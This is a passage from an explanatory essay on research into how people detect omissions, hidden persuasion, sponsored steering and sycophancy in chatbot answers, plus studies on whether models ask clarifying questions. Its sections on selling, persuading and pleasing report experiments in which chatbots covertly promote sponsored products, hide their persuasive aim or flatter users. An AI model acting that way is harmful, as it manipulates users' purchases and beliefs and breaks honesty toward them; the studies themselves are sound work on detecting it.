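Clinicians did better when they had the source open and were looking for omissions. In a small study by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, three clinicians compared AI-written summaries with the original consultations or hospital records and highlighted important content that was missing. Working unaided, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per summary.

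Fox and colleagues call this figure an optimistic upper bound, because clinicians in ordinary practice don't always have the source beside them. But it could also be too low, because the study used GPT-5 to label which omissions counted. In the hospital records, GPT-5 marked nearly half of the original sentences as important and missing, and clinicians who passed over some of these may have thought they didn't belong in a summary. Two clinicians who independently labelled omissions in the same records reached an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, so even experts differ somewhat about what a summary should include.

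Bedi and colleagues built software to flag source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary. When clinicians used it, the share of omissions that either they or the software marked rose to 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians' own highlights covered 60.3% of omissions, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The software had to flag 62% of the original sentences in the hospital records to keep missed omissions within the researchers' target. A clinician who reads all of those sentences loses much of the benefit of having a summary.

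False statements have an easier remedy, which is to link each claim to its source. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that omissions have no equivalent, and that the only complete solution is to read the patient's full record. A householder who asks a chatbot about heat pumps has no such record, and would have to learn about the subject to find out what the answer left out.

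### Giving the reader something to look for

AI models also struggle to notice omissions. Fox and colleagues made 500 flawed medical notes by removing a fact from a sound note, or by adding or altering one. They tested eight ways of instructing an AI to judge notes against a transcript of the consultation. Counting ties as half, the AI scored the flawed note below the sound one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed. Guessing would achieve 50%.

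Rewording the instructions or asking repeatedly made little practical difference. The AI did better when told to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. One version of this caught 25% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the sound notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Fox and colleagues reason that a question like "is anything missing?" gives the AI nothing to examine, but that it can search a note for a specific fact, such as a penicillin allergy.

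A list isn't enough without some sense of which facts matter, because every text leaves something out. A cruder method that flagged a note if any fact was missing would have flagged 98.7% of the sound notes. It would be right about nearly every omission, but like Bilal, who rejected most answers whether they were right or wrong, it wouldn't help separate good notes from bad ones. Importance is also hard to judge consistently, and two leading AI models that graded the same facts agreed barely more often than chance until the researchers gave them written criteria.

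This fits the finding that experts and people who already have criteria are better at noticing omissions. They can check whether the description mentions the warranty, instead of relying, as everyone else must, on whether it seems complete. The explanation is plausible but not established, because Fox and colleagues tested AI models, not people.

### Announcing the gap to the householder

If the chatbot gives the householder a list that includes radiator size, he can check his house against it, but he can't write that list himself. The chatbot, an installer or a second AI set up to find the first one's omissions has to tell him what was left out.

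An announcement can be valuable even if it contains no facts about his house. Suppose a heat pump would leave him £1,500 better off if his radiators are large enough. If they are too small, he must spend another £3,000 and ends up £1,500 worse off. There is a 40% chance that they are too small, and a survey that settles the matter costs £200. With a silent omission he buys the pump, expecting to gain £1,500, and on average gains

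0.6 × £1,500 − 0.4 × £1,500 = £300

If the chatbot mentions that it hasn't considered the radiators, he can pay for the survey and buy only if they are large enough. His average gain is then

0.6 × £1,500 − £200 = £700

One sentence is worth £400 to him, although the chatbot knows no more about his radiators than before.

A vaguer notice, such as one saying that the answer may not cover everything, would probably help much less because it doesn't specify what is missing. Readers of the one-sided school articles already felt they had unanswered questions, but they still recommended the option that their half of the arguments favoured.

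If the chatbot instead lists all 26 further factors it hasn't considered, the householder may not see which of them could cost him £3,000. Gurney and colleagues make a similar point about drug labels, where readers can miss a warning about heart attacks among warnings about dry mouth.

The same figures show when the radiators are worth mentioning. The survey helps only if they are too small, in which case it saves him £1,500, so it is worth its £200 only if the chance of that is above about 13%. If the chatbot had good grounds to put the chance at 5%, a householder who paid for the survey would be £125 worse off on average, and the chatbot could reasonably have not mentioned the radiators.

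## Whether people notice that an answer serves another aim

Suppose the householder asks a chatbot to compare two heat pumps. It tells him that the first has a long warranty and that some owners of the second complain about noise. Both statements are true, but the chatbot left out that the second is cheaper and that the first is noisy too. If it chose its facts to sell him the first pump, he could check every sentence and find nothing false. A chatbot might also choose facts to change his mind about a public question, or to please him.

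### Selling

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

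Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
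| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade without a label, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured, so most people's problem was that they never suspected bias at all. Even if everyone who reported bias had chosen a sponsored book, about half of the others must have chosen one too.

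The chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise didn't predict which conversations ended with the person choosing one. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and short, unenthusiastic descriptions of them. The chatbots rarely made up claims. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. If the pattern holds for heat pumps, the householder could read a fair description of the advertised pump and still be misled by what the chatbot says about the other pumps.

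The steering did these readers little harm, since sponsored books were on average as good as the others. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and they kept it about as often whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. When they learned what it had been doing, about 5% of them took the dollar instead.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI about purchases or personal problems. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Two of the three AI advisers were secretly meant to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly 5 to 8. On the financial decisions, most participants still called these two advisers helpful (86.8% and 78.9%, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one), though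 the lower ratings may mean that some people sensed a problem.

Noticing the steering doesn't always stop it from working. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, had a shopping assistant favour one of two products, under instructions not to lie. About 61% of participants noticed, perhaps because a preference is easier to spot when there are only two products. Overall, about 36% would have made the opposite choice if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was weaker among people who had noticed, but it didn't disappear. (The purchases were hypothetical, so ignoring the suspicion cost them nothing.)

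Advertisements can also appear in conversations that have nothing to do with shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people everyday tasks to do with a chatbot, which included product recommendations in its replies to some of them. Between 67% and 88% of the people who got these replies noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" icon said they hadn't seen it. People rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any, though each group had only about 30 people.

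In *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* (Inside Retail), Tang and Shin advise users to look for disclosure text, unfamiliar brands and abrupt changes of tone. These signs could expose a clumsy advertisement, but they wouldn't help much against a chatbot that describes a rival product without enthusiasm.

### Advertising rules in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear below the answer with a "sponsored" label, and only adults on the free plan or the cheapest paid plan see them, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. OpenAI says in its principles, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*, that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that separate systems select the ads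 and write the replies.

By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used ChatGPT Ads, and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI at first kept advertisements out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. In August it began to accept some health and finance advertisements, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March. Early in the year, Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of advertisements, and the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for any in Gemini, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*.

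The book experiment suggests that keeping advertisements out of the answer matters much more than labelling them. Listing sponsored books first had little effect when the chatbot described every book neutrally. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, labels barely reduced its effect. But users would be poor at noticing if a company put advertisements in the answer anyway, so somebody with access to the system would have to check. OpenAI's promise also doesn't cover a chatbot that an installer runs on its own website.

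### Persuading

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI or a person. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. People also gave more of a £1 bonus to charity when the AI persuaded them than when professional fundraisers did.

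The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

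*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had already linked the number of claims to persuasion, and found that an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. These are correlations, but experiments that remove the facts support them. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that argued against conspiracy theories. Only the version told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument did clearly worse. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (Vanguard, 2025) describes studies in which political chatbots were also far less persuasive without facts.

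In Hackenburg and Wagner's experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people rated an AI as more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

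Costello and colleagues also found that telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, presumably because few facts support them. That safeguard would protect people less on a question such as whether the government should subsidise heat pumps, where an AI could cite many facts for either side.

### How a knowledge gap helps a persuader

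A listener can check whether a claim is true, or think of a fact that supports the other side. Both are harder for someone who knows little about the subject. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking 37 claims takes 74 minutes, while the median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

Suppose that two people start with even odds that the subsidy is a good idea. Each claim in its favour that they can't answer raises those odds by 5%, and each one they can answer has no effect. An expert who can answer 30 of the 37 claims ends up at 58%, since 1.05^7 is about 1.4. A householder who can answer only 7 ends up at 81%. If he had heard 12 claims and answered 2, he would have ended up at 62%. So each extra claim tends to sway the householder more than the expert, because he knows less and is less likely to be able to answer it.

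The measured effect of knowledge is smaller. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Unanswered claims may be only part of the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, and that people may treat its length as a sign of a strong case. Some of the persuasion may be reasonable, since learning relevant facts should sometimes change a person's mind.

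Specialists can also be influenced on questions where the facts leave room for judgment. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out causes from data) analyse a dataset with an AI agent. At each of four steps, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that method. Participants chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned it. Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, but anyone who read these justifications would have thought the experts had made up their own minds.

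Watching for obvious pressure wouldn't help much. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study of 10,101 people in which one version of Gemini had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. It used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in only 8.8% of its replies, yet it still changed some people's beliefs. A version told to manipulate people used these tactics in 30.3% of its replies. How often a model used them didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people.

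### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In most of these experiments, people had a dedicated conversation about one issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

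Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to have an openly persuasive conversation.

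The covert result depends on how often the topic came up as well as on how well the chatbot argued when it did. It is therefore good evidence that covert persuasion on a given policy would change few minds across a whole population of users. It is weaker evidence about a single conversation with someone who has asked about the subject. The householder, for example, brings up heat pumps himself and may spend half an hour on them.

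### Pleasing

A chatbot that aims to please slants its answers according to what the user has revealed about himself. Without saying anything false, it may emphasise the savings and say little about radiators if the householder sounds keen on a heat pump, or do the reverse if he sounds doubtful.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people say they spot sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025, and analysed those about sycophancy. The most obvious sign was praise for ordinary questions. Some users tested the chatbot with material they already knew, such as a deliberately bad business plan. Others pretended to be a different person, compared several chatbots, or noticed that the answer changed when they rephrased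 the question.

The householder could use the last method even though he knows little about heating, by asking once as an enthusiast and then, in a new conversation, as a sceptic. If the chatbot recommends the pump the first time and advises against it the second, at least one of the answers probably depends more on the attitude he showed than on his house, though he still wouldn't know which answer to believe.

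Some of the Reddit users responded by telling the chatbot to adopt a more critical persona or giving it blunter instructions. Others, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, sought the affirmation.

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed blatant agreement, commercial motives and intrusive questions, but they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or regarded them as normal for a chatbot. Most resisted the replies they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining.

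Both studies rely largely on what users say, and neither can show how often people notice sycophancy in their own conversations. Reddit complaints about flattery come only from people who noticed it, so they leave out anyone it fooled. Shi's participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which chatbot users normally don't, and they described how they would react instead of making a decision with consequences. People probably notice gushing praise more easily than quiet agreement. If so, a company that responded to complaints by removing the praise could leave its users with a chatbot that agrees with them just as much but whose sycophancy is harder to notice.

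### Telling people about the aim

A listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade him can give the speaker's arguments less weight, even if he knows nothing about the subject. Several experiments have tested whether people do this when someone tells them the speaker's aim.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 when nothing was disclosed. Adding a prominent "AI-generated" label made almost no difference (13.1 points). A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved by 6.3 points.

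The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. The European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure that users know this since August 2026, but people in this experiment needed to know the chatbot's purpose. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that labels on written political messages haven't worked either.

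Disclosing a chatbot's instructions depends on the honesty of whoever wrote them, so it is encouraging that a general warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 American participants. The researchers told some participants that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in their political attitudes by about 48%. In the second experiment, also telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant difference.

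These two papers can't show whether people became better at recognising slanted answers, because every chatbot in them was trying to persuade. People who began discounting everything a chatbot said would have produced the same result. The warning didn't significantly lower participants' reported trust in AI, which suggests that they didn't become suspicious of everything, but their reports may not match how they would treat the next answer. If most answers are fair, discounting all of them would probably do more harm than good.

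Disclosure has failed in other settings. The warning and labels in Salvi's experiment had no clear effect on which books people chose. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably make its case against a conspiracy theory less persuasive. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment with 2,500 people. Participants who wrote about social issues with a biased AI moved toward its position whether or not the researchers warned them.

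Some of these differences may have a sensible reason. Good evidence that a conspiracy theory is false is no worse because the person presenting it wants to persuade. But when a policy has reasonable arguments on both sides, a listener who knows that the speaker wants to persuade can infer that he has probably left out half of them. The book buyers' case is more worrying because a shopper who sees a "Sponsored" label knows to be careful about the praise for one book, but can't learn from the label that the chatbot has been unfair to the others.

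### Weak effects and unnoticed effects

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion were as powerful in the world as it is in experiments, we should be able to see it working, but he finds no evidence of this. A lack of reported cases is only weak evidence about influence that people don't notice. However, the randomised trial by Velez and colleagues could measure such influence whether or not anyone reported it, and it found very little.

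The book experiment also shows that persuasion works less well when a chatbot hides its aim. Compared with neutral descriptions, persuasion increased the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points when the chatbot wasn't told to hide it, and by only 14 when it was. The chatbots hid their aim mostly by doing less to persuade, giving fewer caveats about other books and tailoring their recommendations less to the shopper. But 14 points is still a large effect for a seller, and only 14.6% of the shoppers exposed to hidden persuasion reported any bias. The detection scores imply that around 10% of people also reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so the hidden persuasion itself may have alerted only about one person in twenty.

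This is consistent with the tiny effect over eight weeks. A book buyer has already raised the subject, usually has no settled opinion about the books on offer, and decides within minutes. The people in the political trial already had a view, talked about the policy only when it came up, and didn't have to act on it. Political opinions also have time to drift back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

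A householder choosing a heat pump is much more like the book buyer. He will probably decide once, soon after asking, and if his opinion of the pump fades over the following ten months, that will not get him his money back.

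## What the assistant does not know about the user

A homeowner buying a heat pump knows that his back bedroom is always cold and that he may sell the house in three years. A chatbot has information about why such facts matter to the purchase, but it doesn't have the facts themselves unless he mentions them. He may well not, because he doesn't know that they matter.

### An answer that fits somebody else

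*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient tells a model that she is throwing up and may have food poisoning. She doesn't mention that she has diabetes and has skipped her insulin because she isn't eating. The model doesn't ask, and suggests small sips of water and bland food, which is sensible advice for most people who are vomiting. She sees nothing wrong with the answer, since it describes food poisoning correctly. To notice that the advice doesn't fit her, she would have to know that vomiting after missed insulin can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

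In July 2026, the researchers ran this case and three others on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication, but all three recognised the danger when she later volunteered that she had skipped her insulin. They did better with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", all opening with emergency warnings and questions. The problem seems to arise when messages sound harmless, but four cases written to illustrate it can't show how common it is.

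Most users would have no reason to complain about such answers. Suppose 3 in 100 people who type the message about food poisoning have diabetes and need urgent care. The standard answer suits the other 97. If a question about diabetes takes ten seconds to answer, asking all 100 people takes about 17 minutes of their time in total and identifies the three who need urgent care.

People do notice some mismatches between an answer and what they need. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 45 of 194 conversations went wrong. The most common problem, in 15 conversations, was that the model answered a different question from the one the user meant. Users rated their satisfaction with those conversations at 2.80 on average, compared with 4.54 when nothing had gone wrong. But it is much easier to notice that an answer is about the wrong subject than that an answer about heat pumps assumes a different sort of house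 from the user's.

A model can have the facts about a user and still use them badly. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) found 178 failures in a system's reviews of patients' medication. Factual errors made up 14% of them, and the rest involved context, such as applying a standard protocol without adjusting it for the patient.

### The Oxford study

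*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) is a randomised study of how much is lost in communication between a model and its user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

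The 1,298 British participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

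| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which still implies a success rate below half. People with and without a model did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Across all the groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing.

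So the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, and left participants naming one in about a third of cases at best. The first drop, of roughly 26 points, fits the idea that users didn't pass on everything the model needed. But the second drop was larger, and it happened after the model had already mentioned something relevant. (The models' 95% may be slightly flattering. One match was enough to score, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had an easier test.)

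Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, barely better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those the user added symptoms later. One person with gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian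 emergency line.

In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all symptoms of a life-threatening bleed. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The Reuters story in Newsmax's *Study* (2026) contrasts the wording, "terrible" in one message and "worst headache ever" in the other. But only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly. That difference matters more than the wording, and a doctor would have asked the other person about it.

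This study's findings may not generalise. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may talk about made-up symptoms differently from their own. The data also date from August to October 2024, and OpenAI says its current models are significantly better at health questions. The Oxford team plans to repeat the study over time and in other countries, according to Newsmax, but no repeat with human participants and newer models seems to have been published yet.

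Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real people in tests of medical chatbots. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with an AI playing the patient, the AI named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. Its scores on the different scenarios were also unrelated to theirs. Testing a medical chatbot only on simulated patients will probably make it seem safer than it is.

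### How often models ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether language models ask for clarification when a user leaves out something they need to know. It used 1,000 general questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When the researchers asked ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the models simply received the questions, even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time. They asked even less often when they also had relevant passages from Wikipedia.

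Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it, possibly because training rewards answers that human raters find helpful. I think this slightly overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity. Most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their apparent success was just a tendency to call questions ambiguous, much like Bilal's tendency to reject answers.

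Models ask more often when the gap is obvious. The five models tested in *Wrong with Confidence* asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of prompts from which the researchers had removed the thing the question was about. When they answered anyway, they were less accurate than with the full question, with 97 answers changing from right to wrong and only 20 from wrong to right. A question about the price of a heat pump looks complete, so models may well ask for clarification less often than they did here.

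Models from different companies also ask questions at very different rates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, on office work with some of the instructions missing. GPT-5.2 asked the user something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through, by which time an agent may have done a good deal of work based on a wrong guess.

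An assistant can also ask too many questions. In *LHAW* (2026), which used similar tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

### Making models ask

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. They started from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked nothing in 90.1% of its first replies to health questions. Using adjusted prompts and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for the behaviour its developers want), they made the Wayfinding AI, which asked a specific clarifying question in 87.7% of its first replies.

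In a blinded comparison, 130 people tried the Wayfinding AI and another version on their own health questions. They found the Wayfinding AI more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The Wayfinding AI also displayed its questions in a separate column from its answers, so the training may not explain all of the difference.

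The column was there because, in a previous round, only 1 of 10 participants directly answered the AI's questions. The AI's responses were long, and people skimmed them and missed the questions or didn't think they needed to reply. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical. The same could easily happen to the patient with diabetes. When Hua and colleagues typed her opening message into ChatGPT, it did ask about major medical conditions, but only in the third of four questions below a long list of advice.

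*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that asking improves accuracy. The researchers, from Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom checker. One let the user guide the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user. For participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers checked whether the assistant's five best guesses included it. The interviewing versions had 27.6% higher accuracy on average.

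Two of these versions used the standard questions that medical students learn and were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. The difference could be due to chance. A householder might likewise get most of the benefit from a chatbot that asked everyone the same few questions about insulation, radiators and plans to move.

These participants described their own symptoms, which meets Goh's objection to made-up scenarios. But the study scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, not what people concluded from it. The Oxford results suggest a lot can go wrong when people draw those conclusions. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used a structured agent were more likely to feel prepared for a doctor's appointment than people who used a plain chatbot. Clinicians also rated the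 agent's conversations as better fitted to each patient. Neither result shows whether the appointments went better.

A model can also ask many questions and miss the important one. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask about urgent matters before giving advice, the number of first replies that gave home-care advice too early fell from 9 in 12 to none. They then tried a simulated patient who revealed only what the model asked about. Her diabetes came up early in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations and found that in 30% the model never asked the few decisive questions. In another 40%, it gave a vague answer even after it had learned enough to give a definite one.

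In the same instruction, Hua and colleagues asked the models for a short summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The models wrote this summary in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it. A summary like this could also serve as a check on shared understanding, because a patient who reads "no long-term illness" can correct it if it is wrong.

### What users can't put into words

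The householder can easily describe the cold bedroom once somebody asks about it, but other knowledge is harder to pass on. Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what a person knows and uses without being able to state it fully, such as how to ride a bicycle or recognise a friend's face. The householder may know exactly how his house feels on a windy night and still be unable to describe it in a way that tells an engineer where the heat escapes. An installer could walk round and find the draught, whereas a chatbot that relies on the householder's description has much less to go on, however good its questions are.

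Experts' tacit knowledge also helps them use a chatbot. A doctor senses which symptoms are worth mentioning and which suggestions don't fit. Some people would conclude that an exchange can only be as good as the user. Fenoglio gives a philosophical argument for this view: a model's output has practical standing only if people take it up.

A trial with 68 medical students gives some support to the idea that users' competence matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. The students with the model therefore didn't need to know the answer already, and their training may have helped them describe the case or judge the model's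 suggestions. Members of the public got no such benefit in the Oxford study, but the two studies used different cases and scoring, so competence may not explain the whole difference.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good exchange either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only slightly better than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone. The Fitbit experiment is the best evidence that the user's competence isn't decisive. It assigned people to different versions of the assistant at random, so the groups should have been about equally competent, yet the assistant was more accurate when it interviewed the user. Competence matters most when the chatbot lets the user decide what to mention.

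### Judging what another person lacks

A model needs some idea of what the user doesn't know to ask the right question or pitch an explanation well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a related ability. They showed more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to estimate how hard each question was for students. The questions came from English reading tests, the American SAT and medical licensing exams, and the true difficulty was based on real students' results.

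The researchers measured how well each model ranked the questions by difficulty, where 1 means the same order as the students' results and 0 means no relationship. The average was 0.28, with 0.41 for SAT mathematics but only 0.13 for the medical questions. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34, so greater ability didn't reliably help. The models also tended to underestimate the questions' difficulty, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

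People often struggle to imagine not knowing what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Li and colleagues found something similar in AI models. The models often easily answered questions that students got wrong, and their own mistakes predicted which questions students would find hard even less well than their difficulty estimates did. Telling a model to act as a weak student didn't reliably make it answer like one. Averaging its difficulty estimates across several such roles helped a little, raising the mean score from 0.28 to 0.35.

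This is the reverse of the mistake Dreyfuss and Raux found, where people expected AI to struggle with whatever people find hard. A chatbot that overestimates the householder might mention flow temperature without explaining it, or assume he would have mentioned it if his radiators were small. But the exam test is harder than a conversation in one respect, because it offered no individual student to observe, while the householder's messages contain clues about how much he knows.

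Models do pick up clues about the user. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues used probes, like those that read the board position from Othello-GPT, to extract an open language model's apparent estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built a chatbot with a dashboard that showed these estimates during the conversation and let users change them. Participants liked seeing the estimates, and the dashboard helped some notice biased behaviour by the chatbot.

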